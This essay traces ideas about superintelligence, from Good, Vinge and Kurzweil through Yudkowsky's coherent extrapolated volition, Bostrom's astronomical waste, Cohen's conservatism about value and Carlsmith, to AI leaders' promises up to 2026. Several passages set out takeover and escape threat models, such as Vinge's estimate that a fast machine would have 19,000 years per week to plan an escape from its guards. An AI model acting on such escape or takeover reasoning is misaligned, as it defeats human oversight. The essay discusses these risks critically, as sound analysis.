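Good's argument supports the claim that machines could improve themselves, but does not show how fast. Suppose each generation works twice as fast as the last, and needs *d* times as much research to design its successor. If the first design takes two years, the design after *n* further generations takes

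2 × (*d* / 2)ⁿ years.

If *d* is 1, the designs take two years, one year, six months and so on, and together they take less than four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but people would have little time to react. If *d* is 2, every design takes two years, and progress is steady. If *d* is 3, the designs take two years, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows down. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, debated at length whether one system could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected many firms to share the gains.

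Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also lost his optimism. In notes from 1998, which Barrat found, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by the machines.

### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name, the singularity. Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that greater-than-human intelligence would change life on earth as much as the arrival of humans had. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, but people can adapt thousands of times faster by testing ideas in their heads. Machines that ran such tests faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. Vinge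 said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working there. This is close to Popper's argument that nobody can foresee discoveries that nobody has made. On this view, nobody can promise that a utopia will follow. Vinge could imagine a golden age in which people lived almost for ever, but also human extinction, or a world in which humanlike minds were kept only to do menial tasks.

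Vinge doubted that anyone could control such a machine. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape for each week of theirs. Developers could build strict rules into it, but he expected the rules to make it less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them. He had hoped that linking people closely to computers would be safer, until a reviewer pointed out that this could create a "sinister elite" similar to Bernal's scientists.

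He also thought that if the singularity was possible, it was inevitable. Each advance in automation brings economic and military advantages, so a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This is a better argument than the Moscow physicist's appeal to logic, because it explains why people would keep going. But rivals do sometimes give up an advantage when they can check on each other. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where tests were easy to detect. An agreement on AI would also depend on governments being able to detect violations.

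### Kurzweil's curves

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil was more confident about what would happen and when. He collected examples of technologies that improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, including computer chips, gene sequencing and brain scanning, and projected the trends forward. He dated the singularity to 2045, according to LessWrong, a website about rationality and AI. He expected it to end ageing and merge people with machines.

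Some of his earlier forecasts have come due.

| Forecast | Year he made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer would beat the best human chess player within about ten years | 1990 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| People would create most text by speaking to computers by 2009 | 1999 | People still typed most of it |
| People would rarely use paper books by 2019 | 1999 | Americans bought more than 600 million printed books that year |
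| A $1,000 computer would match the brain's 20 million billion calculations a second by 2019 | 1999 | Graphics chips at about that price were more than a hundred times slower |

In 2002 Kurzweil also bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincing judges that it was human. Many experts thought this far too early. But in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and a program took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires a much longer conversation, but his date now looks reasonable. He seems to have been better at predicting what machines could do than whether people would change their habits. Cheap computers improved more slowly than he expected, but AI improved about as fast as he expected, partly because companies spent billions of dollars on large data centres.

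The curves do not show how long the growth will continue. According to doc.surf's *Technological singularity*, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig noted that improvement in any one technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, speeding up and then levelling off. The beginning of such a curve looks just like endless growth. For example, a technology that doubles every year without limit would at first look the same as one that starts the same way but can never exceed 1,000.

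| Year | No limit | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Kurzweil argued that when one technology levels off, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This has often happened in computing, but a long run of improvement does not tell us where it will end, as Malthus said of sheep breeding.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

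Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about superintelligence. In *Sites*, a message announcing his new web pages, the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that the meaning of life for the time being was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He thought a powerful enough self-improving machine would turn out to be good even if nobody designed it to be. Godwin had made a similar assumption about people, that anyone who clearly understood a moral truth would act on it.

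In 2002 Yudkowsky concluded that his old designs would have killed everyone if they had worked. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he had long known technology could wipe out humanity, but had felt that the singularity itself could not go wrong. He now thought that a machine could be brilliant at pursuing a terrible goal. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, warned that an AI could harm people out of indifference rather than malice, because it might use up scarce resources that they need.

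Developers often say that if they slow down to work on safety, more careless rivals will overtake them. Yudkowsky answered that being the best of the competing projects would not save anyone if the best was still unsafe. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied below the essay that making AI safe would probably take longer than building it, so whoever finished the safety work first was unlikely to win the race. Both could be right, which is a reason to want an agreement that binds every developer. Yudkowsky later called for a moratorium and, according to the wiki biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025.

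### Asking what people would want

A machine that people can control still needs a goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against giving it a short list of moral principles. People care about hundreds of things, so a machine that pursued only ten of them might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. The programmers might also get the list wrong, and a machine built to follow the list forever would not let anyone correct the mistake.

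Yudkowsky illustrated his alternative with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It should then act where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

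Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people held them. He suggested that a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. Within two days he had doubts about fixing these rules in advance. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine should shut down safely.

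Under the proposal, the programmers write a procedure for finding out what people want, rather than a blueprint for a good society. The answer might be to replace the procedure or switch it off. Yudkowsky thought the programmers should be able to stop the process but not direct it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He was so worried that people would waste time designing the future that he banned speculation about the results from his mailing list, unless the speaker donated ten dollars for each 48 hours of argument.

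Even so, the programmers would make choices that could affect the answer, such as whose wishes to count and how far to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky would begin with all living human beings and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might then vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. This was humble, but without such a bill minorities would have to rely on the goodwill of everyone else.

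He was also counting on people's wishes becoming more alike as they learned more. Knowledge would settle many disagreements, as it would for Fred, but if Berlin was right, well-informed judges could still disagree about how much weight to give mercy. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the machine to what most people would predictably want in common if they were improved in this way. It recommends the idea only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal. Nearly everyone might agree on preventing famine or extinction but disagree about much else. In that case, the machine's work would be closer to Popper's fight against concrete evils than to building a perfect society.

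Berlin had also warned that rulers who claim to know what people "really" want can use that claim to justify coercing them. Yudkowsky saw this danger. He wrote that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know better. He allowed the machine to go further because it could predict Fred's wishes much more accurately. But Fred could not check its predictions, and an AI with a hidden flaw would also claim to know his wishes better than he did.

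### Bostrom's sum

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He took it to contain about 10¹³ stars and supposed that ten billion people could live around each, which makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10²³ possible lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly thirty trillion lives a second. (Bostrom said "over" ten trillion.) If people could live as computer simulations, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ a second.

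This looks like an argument for the greatest possible speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. The stars will last for billions of years, and any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. Extinction would lose everything. Let *p* be the chance that humanity ever settles the stars, *T* the number of years it could use them, and *D* the delay. The expected value is proportional to

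*p* × (*T* − *D*).

Suppose *T* is a billion years and *p* is 50 per cent. Raising *p* to 51 per cent would be worth a delay of almost twenty million years, and a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised *p* by more than one in 200 million. Bostrom therefore told utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, that their first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk. He used the term to mean the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve.

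The arithmetic is correct, but a delay does not always make people safer. Ten extra years are well worth it if developers use them to learn how to control AI, but they make things worse if developers learn nothing and a nuclear war breaks out in the meantime. The people "lost" are also only possible people, and someone who thinks that failing to create a person harms nobody will not count them. Bostrom accepted that anyone who cares only about people alive now has more reason to hurry, because those people need the technology before they die of old age. He returned to this choice in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence.

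By the 2010s, writers on AI commonly described superintelligence as both the worst danger and the best hope. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. He thought a friendly superintelligence would almost eliminate natural threats such as asteroids and reduce many human-caused ones.

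### Whether the argument could excuse atrocities

Critics pointed out that a magnificent future had been promised before. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He did not accuse people who now worry about extinction of wanting atrocities, but he noted that Marx had not expected a regime to terrorise people in his name either.

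The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar charge, though without mentioning Marx, in the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Torres asked whether any means would be off limits if the end was a utopia for 10⁵⁸ simulated people. Bostrom had called the world wars "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, and discussed pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as ways to protect the future. Torres also quoted an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

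A ruler could misuse that calculation by convincing himself that killing half a million people would lower the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, and was therefore justified. Nobody can measure such a small change, so nobody could prove him wrong, but he would have no good evidence for his figure either. A massacre could just as easily raise the risk by starting a war.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, had already answered an earlier short book by Torres in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). He conceded that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom's early work were fair, but argued that people can care about the far future without being utilitarians, counting simulated people or relying on tiny probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought good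 policies might cut such risks by 1 to 10 per cent. He also said that the objection about mass murder applies to every theory that judges acts only by their results, and that longtermists give high priority to peace and disarmament.

An argument can also be sound even if people abuse it. Eugenicists used the science of heredity to justify sterilising people, yet children do inherit traits from their parents. Likewise, Stalin's crimes don't refute the claim that future people matter. But if we can foresee that powerful people will misuse a moral argument, we have reason to limit what they may do in its name, even if we believe it. Leader Maynard's work on mass killing suggests that the fear of extinction may be easier to misuse than the hope of utopia, since killers usually claim to be defending their people against a threat.

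As a safeguard, Singer would reduce the risk of extinction by means that also help people alive now or soon. He thought that enabling people to escape poverty and get an education was as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-term future. When a forum reposted his article, one reader replied that AI safety research would surely reduce the risk more. The reader is probably right about extinction, but Singer's rule works well as a limit. It allows better vaccines and safer AI, which help people alive today, and forbids sacrificing those people. Torres would give equal weight to people whenever they live, but would drop the goal of filling space with new people and make climate change a priority.

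Belfield favoured speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. He opposed mass surveillance because he thought the main dangers came from governments and large companies, which should be watched instead. He also defended Ord's proposal of a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would make itself safe and then decide what to do with its future, before redesigning people or settling much of space. This would keep any one group from imposing its own utopia, and people might choose to stay on Earth as they are. But someone would have to stop impatient people from leaving Earth early, perhaps for centuries, and whoever had the power to do that could also decide when the reflection ended.

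## The value of the world that already exists

When Bostrom counted the lives that humanity might lose through delay, it made no difference whose lives they were. Someone who reasons only in this way has no grounds for keeping today's people, languages or forests if better ones could take their place. Jonas had argued that human beings should not be replaced, since he held that true humanity already exists. Near the end of his life G. A. Cohen, the socialist who criticised Marx's reliance on abundance, extended this defence to good things of many kinds. He argued that they have "existing value", which gives us a reason to keep them even if something better could replace them.

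### Valuing a thing and valuing the value in it

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". He thought that people who care only about the amount of value in the world treat everything like banknotes. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) describes two people who each lose a ten-dollar note and end up with the other's. Neither has anything to regret, because a banknote matters only for what it can buy. Cohen's own example was someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. This person cares about beauty but not about the statue, which he treats as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

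A maximiser, who always wants the largest total of value, has to exchange an old statue worth 100 for a new one worth 101. The total rises by 1, but it does not include the loss of that particular statue. Subtracting something for the sadness of people who loved the old statue would not account for this loss, because they are sad about the statue itself, and a pill that cheered them up would not replace it.

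Cohen had two other reasons for keeping things. One is that a thing can have personal value. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives the example of a woman who keeps her wedding dress because it is hers. The other is that people should accept some things as given. Cohen imagined a man who gradually replaces defective parts of his flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called this "a ghastly scenario". This example is less convincing than the statue, since people with failing hearts are usually glad to get a pacemaker.

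Cohen accepted some change. He was content for All Souls, the Oxford college where he worked, to change as long as it remained the same college, but he did not want anyone to turn it into a better research centre if that would make it a different one. Pugh and colleagues add that installing electricity there respected the college, whereas building a glass tower in the main quad would not, even if it were built gradually.

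### Why valuing something includes wanting it to last

Cohen's principle seems too broad. Nebel points out that we have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, and that nobody holds on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Both are good things that exist, so we need an account of which good things to keep.

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks for the answer in what it means to value something. He thinks that someone who claimed to value a friendship but saw no reason to want it to continue would not really value it. Nebel sets out how this favours existing things. Valuing something partly means being attached to it, we can be attached only to what we know, and we can know only what exists. We may come to love a replacement later, but we cannot love it yet. The account also fits the sandcastle, because part of what we value in a sandcastle is that the tide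 will wash it away.

This attachment-based account explains our loyalty to familiar things better than Cohen does, but it gives us no reason to keep a coral reef that nobody has ever seen. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also appeals to attachment, arguing that we have reason to keep what people are attached to because breaking attachments is painful. A maximiser could easily accept that, since maximisers already count pain. But if pain were the only reason, a drug that made everyone forget an old statue would remove any objection to destroying it.

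### A world ten per cent better

Suppose a superintelligence offers to replace every person, language and forest overnight with something ten per cent better. The new people would be happier and kinder, the new languages more expressive and the new forests richer in species.

Most of us would refuse the exchange because it would kill eight billion people who had not agreed to it. We can object to that without any theory of existing value, so it gives Cohen the least support. The languages and forests are a better test of his view. Suppose that everyone survives and wakes up fluent in a new language, with their memories intact and every book translated. Every pun and rhyme that depended on the old words would be gone, along with the languages in which people's grandparents spoke to them. I think most people would feel that something was lost, even if they preferred the new poems.

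Whether the loss is large enough to justify refusing is another matter. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen told readers not to expect him to say how much weight his principle should have. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, puts the choice into a formula. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* has because it exists, we should make the exchange only if

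*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

If today's world is worth 100, the answer depends on the extra weight as follows.

| Extra weight for existing things | Today's world counts as | Accept a world worth 110? | Accept a world worth 130? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 per cent | 105 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 per cent | 120 | No | Yes |
| 50 per cent | 150 | No | No |

Bader finds an odd consequence. With a weight of 20 per cent, we should refuse the world worth 110 and accept the one worth 130. But if someone chooses the first by mistake, it then exists and counts as 132, so we should not correct the mistake by exchanging it for the world worth 130.

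Giving extra weight to what already exists is less strange than it looks. A couple may agree that they should have waited five years before having a child, when they would have had more money and a different child. They would still be right not to exchange the child they have. But the formula doesn't explain why the extra weight should be 20 per cent rather than 2, and Bader himself suspects that adding value to existing things is the wrong way to show that they matter. He would rather say that they have a status we must respect.

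Cohen's principle concerns how a better world arrives more than whether it should. English has replaced most of its vocabulary since *Beowulf* without depriving anyone of their language, because each generation altered the language it had inherited and went on using it. As Pugh and colleagues argue, improving something is different from replacing it, and may even be a way of being loyal to it. Parents who teach their daughter to read, for example, improve her abilities without replacing her. A much better world that grew out of this one could therefore satisfy Cohen's principle, while the overnight exchange would not.

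### Diseases and unjust institutions

Cohen's principle covers only things that have value, so it does not require anyone to preserve malaria or forced labour. But Bader asks why existence should count in favour of good things and not against bad ones. If existence made bad things count as 20 per cent worse, a disease that did 10 units of harm would count as 12, and replacing it with a new disease that did 11 would look like progress. Once the new disease existed, it would count as 13.2, so replacing it with a third that did 13 would also look like progress, and a series of such apparent improvements would make everyone sicker.

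The best answer is that we should judge a bad thing the same way whether or not it already exists. We love particular people and places, but we don't hate malaria in particular. We want less illness, whatever causes it, so the maximiser's way of thinking is largely right about harms.

Many things are good and bad at once. Sometimes people can keep the good and get rid of the bad. Slavery paid for some of Britain's finest country houses, and people could abolish slavery and keep the houses. In other cases, the good and the bad can't be separated. Sign languages are as rich as spoken ones, but they might eventually have no native signers if doctors could cure all deafness at birth. Many Deaf people also do not regard deafness as an illness. A conservative in Cohen's sense can support the cure if parents want it, but should admit that something valuable may be lost.

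Cohen would not have removed every human fault. He said that traits such as envy are part of what makes people the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues reply with the case of a husband who takes a drug to reduce the extreme envy that is ruining his marriage. He gives up an existing trait to save an existing marriage that he values far more.

Cohen held that justice always comes before conservation. This stops slave owners from defending slavery as a way of life they value, but it also weakens his principle a good deal. Cohen thought it unjust for some people to have worse lives than others through bad luck, and being born with less talent is bad luck. Pugh and colleagues infer that he should have supported quite strong genetic enhancement for the less talented, despite his wish to leave human nature alone. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, also finds a conflict between Cohen's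 egalitarianism and his appreciation of the given world. McPherson would replace the egalitarianism with a requirement that everyone have enough.

### The reversal test

People often prefer what they have for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable supplies and others with frequent cuts but lower bills. About 60 per cent of the first group chose to keep their own arrangement, and only 6 per cent chose the other group's. In the second group, 58 per cent wanted to keep their cheaper, less reliable supply. It is unlikely that so many customers already happened to have the arrangement that suited them best. Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs "status quo bias".

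Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down, such as the length of healthy life. Suppose a critic thinks that raising it from 80 years to 90 would do more harm than good. We then ask whether cutting it to 70 would be an improvement. If the critic says no, he must think that about 80 is the best length, or at least better than the lengths near it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since 80 is just where sanitation, medicine and biology have brought us. If he can't explain it, we have reason to suspect bias. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, worried about much longer lives but said it would not want shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord complain that it never explained why the current length would be better than either.

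Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and doorways. A critic of longer life might say that it would also be too disruptive or too risky. Bostrom and Ord therefore offer a second test. Suppose people live to 80, pollution is about to take ten years off everyone's life, and a drug that permanently slows ageing would give those years back. Most people would take it. Decades later the pollution clears, so everyone can now expect to live to 90. Should they take up heavy smoking to get back to 80? If not, a life of 90 years seems better after all, and it is hard to see why taking the drug would have been a mistake without the pollution.

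This is a powerful argument against many objections to changing human beings, but whether it also defeats Cohen is disputed. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, calls his principle a direct theoretical embodiment of status quo bias. In reply to a similar charge, Cohen said that Bostrom and Ord were judging consequences, while he was concerned with how we should treat valuable things. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, finds this reply unconvincing, because a world in which people treat valuable things properly is in one way a better world. But he thinks Cohen has a stronger answer, because the test requires a reason to prefer the present state and Cohen gives one. Cohen's reason is that replacing the existing statue would destroy that particular statue, even if the replacement were better.

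I think Nebel is right that the view passes the test, though passing does not show that it is true. If our feelings about the statue are themselves a product of the bias, Cohen has only turned the bias into a principle. We can check this with cases that involve either loyalty to a thing or attachment to the status quo, but not both. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right, with no accidents and no cost. Driving on the left has no value in itself, so refusing would be mere bias, and few people would defend it. By contrast, after fire destroyed the roof and spire of Notre-Dame in 2019, the status quo was a damaged building. Architects proposed striking new designs, but the French government rebuilt the spire as it had been. People who supported this were loyal to the cathedral rather than to the status quo.

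(Strictly, Cohen's principle covers only things that still exist, so it needs extending to explain why we restore what we have lost.)

However, passing the test does not help the critic of longer life. Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's principle supports living to 90, because it keeps existing people alive rather than replacing them.

### Carlsmith on distrust and control

Cohen thought that wanting mastery over everything was repugnant and, in the extreme, insane. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to explain how reasonable people come to want it. His essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, which he summarised in a lecture at Stanford in 2024, examines the outlook behind Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings about AI. He calls this outlook "deep atheism", meaning a distrust of both nature and other minds.

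The reasoning starts from the claim that nature has no good purpose, so leaving things alone will not ensure that they go well. Greater intelligence does not help, because a chess program can get better at chess without beginning to care about the poor. Competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a room contain anything worth having. Someone who accepts all this will conclude that the future will be good only if an agent with the right values controls it, and people fully trust only their own values.

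Carlsmith points out that this applies to people as well as machines, so by the same reasoning you should fear even your own mother if she became superintelligent. Two people who agree about most things today might want very different universes if each had the power to rearrange every atom.

The step about atoms is the weakest, and Carlsmith admits that it is far from airtight. The world we have is not a random arrangement. Evolution produced forests, and animals that care for their young, so good things can arise without a controller. If Cohen is right, even a controller with excellent values would have reason to leave many of them alone. Carlsmith looks for alternatives to control in gentleness, in the liberal habit of respecting other people's boundaries, and in what he calls "green", a respect for nature and for what we did not make. Boundaries protect more than Cohen's principle does,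 because respecting them means leaving a neighbour's garden alone even if you think nothing in it is worth keeping.

In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith worries that he has made acceptance sound too attractive. He had earlier reminded readers of Timothy Treadwell, who spent summers living among Alaskan grizzly bears until one killed and ate him. He quotes Yudkowsky's furious essay on the death of his nineteen-year-old brother, which refuses to see the death as peaceful or natural. Carlsmith writes that nature is full of suffering and that some bad things are "just bad". We should try to understand them, but we often have to act before we do, and sometimes the right response to a cancer or an invading army is to destroy it. Someone who calmly accepts a child's death from a preventable disease has failed to help the child, not shown respect for nature. This is a good reason to fight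 particular evils, as Popper advised, but not to seek control of everything.

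## What AI leaders promise, and the charge of ideology

Several people who run or finance AI companies promise to end most disease, poverty and compulsory work, and some promise more. They disagree about how to get there. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the rival plans for superintelligence they have sent to Washington, with some hoping to make people safe by spreading powerful AI widely and others by containing it. Their critics call the enterprise an ideology that suits its investors.

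### Andreessen, Altman and Musk

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". He called slowing AI down a form of murder, because AI could save people who would otherwise die. One of the enemies he named was the precautionary principle, of which Jonas's first rule is a version. His murder charge leaves out the people whom careless development might kill and caution could have saved.

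Andreessen denied being a utopian, saying that he takes people as they are and trusts markets over experts. He has a point, since his claim about technology covers only material problems.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. He expected that people would eventually fix the climate, settle space and discover all of physics. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, highlights his claim that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". This could be true of health, since no billionaire today can buy a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but it can't be true of positional goods such as private islands.

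Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023 that there would come a point "where no job is needed". He predicted a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income, but has said much less about who would own the robots.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given the most careful account of how this might happen. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what the world could look like five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He meant roughly a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026.

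Amodei's argument borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, he asked how much a field gains from more intelligence when something else is in short supply. He listed five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. AI might find ways around some of these in time, for example by developing cell experiments to replace slower animal experiments.

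He thought a shortage of intelligence was holding biology back. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another twenty-five years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

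If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, Amodei reasoned, biologists would get fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. He expected this to defeat most infectious disease and cancer, and perhaps to double the human lifespan. He doubted that anyone could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

Suppose, for example, that a new treatment takes ten years to develop. Scientists spend six of those years thinking and designing, and four waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the six years to about three weeks, but the treatment would still take just over four years.

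| | Human scientists | AI, each treatment builds on the last | AI, all ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for one treatment | 10 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Years for ten treatments | 100 if done in sequence | 41 | 4.06 |

If a share *f* of the time cannot be shortened, no amount of intelligence can make a sequence of steps more than 1 / *f* times faster. A tenfold gain would need *f* to be below a tenth. Amodei's forecast therefore relies on most discoveries being independent, so that AI can pursue them in parallel. He thinks they are, but his evidence is mainly his own experience as a biologist. Pursuing them in parallel would also take ten times as many laboratories and volunteers.

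His CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks. We now know which oddity in bacteria deserved attention, but a brilliant biologist in 1990 would have had thousands of others to check. And some treatments cannot be tested quickly. Amodei noted that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years and not yet know they had done so.

He was less confident about politics. He saw no strong reason why AI would advance democracy or peace, since it also helps governments to spy and spread propaganda. He wanted a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that joined them. If this worked, it might bring an "eternal 1991", in which Fukuyama's prediction finally came true.

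The essay is not quite consistent here. Amodei called the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely", yet he concluded that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, at least as a statistical tendency, and that AI would get us there sooner. That conclusion is close to Condorcet's, and it has the same weakness that Malthus found in Condorcet's argument.

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could happen if everything goes right. In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about what could go wrong. It warns of dangers including AI that escapes control, terrorists who use it to make weapons, tyrants or AI companies who use it to seize power, and the loss of jobs. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.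 Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him doubting that our institutions "possess the maturity to wield it".

### What had happened by December 2026

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 blog post, reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. The problem is to determine whether the equations for flowing liquids always have well-behaved solutions. AI also writes most of the software at some AI companies. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic said in a filing that its Claude model wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

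These results fit Amodei's account well. Mathematicians don't need to grow cells or recruit patients, and a computer can check a proof once someone writes it in a suitable language, so hardly any of his five limits apply. For the same reason, success in mathematics is weak evidence of how fast medicine will progress.

The measured effects are smaller where people have to change how they work. Fewer than half of the companies in McKinsey's surveys report that AI has had any effect on their operating profit. Larger effects may only be delayed. Factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s, when owners had rebuilt the factories around them.

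AI's effect on jobs is unsettled. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours in eleven Danish occupations that seemed especially exposed to them. In the same year Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged twenty-two to twenty-five had fallen by about 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations, relative to other jobs. Both findings could be true if employers mostly keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners. But both studies concern much weaker models than those of 2026.

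Nobody can test the forecast about biology yet, because the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. If nobody agrees on when that was, supporters can always say that the period has not started. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises set so far in the future that investors keep funding them and nobody can check them. The term fits Altman's promise about discovering all of physics, but it fits Amodei's forecast less well because he gave a range of years and a list of diseases that people will be able to check. Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote that general AI was not technically feasible, a claim that looks much harder to defend after the results in mathematics.

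### Who would get the benefits

Even if AI multiplied what the world produces, most people would gain only if some of the increase reached them. Andreessen thinks this will happen through markets. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create and the rest goes to others, largely through lower prices. But Nordhaus studied the United States between 1948 and 2001, when competitors could copy most inventions and most adults could earn a wage. If AI does nearly all the work and the price of a refrigerator falls from $500 to $5, someone with no income still can't buy one.

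Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, set out this worry in *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* (December 2024). He observed that money is not very good at buying talent today, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often want something other than money. This gives people who start with nothing a chance to rise. Once AI can do the work of talented people, owners of capital can buy as much talent as the computers can run. Governments also look after their citizens partly because they need workers and taxpayers. Laine concluded that those who owned capital when AI replaced labour would keep their advantage unless people acted to prevent it. A basic income might make everyone else comfortable, but it would not restore their bargaining power.

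Suppose everyone can hire an equally good AI to invest for them, and all wealth grows a thousandfold. Someone with $1,000 ends up with $1 million, someone with $1 million ends up with $1 billion, and someone with nothing still has nothing.

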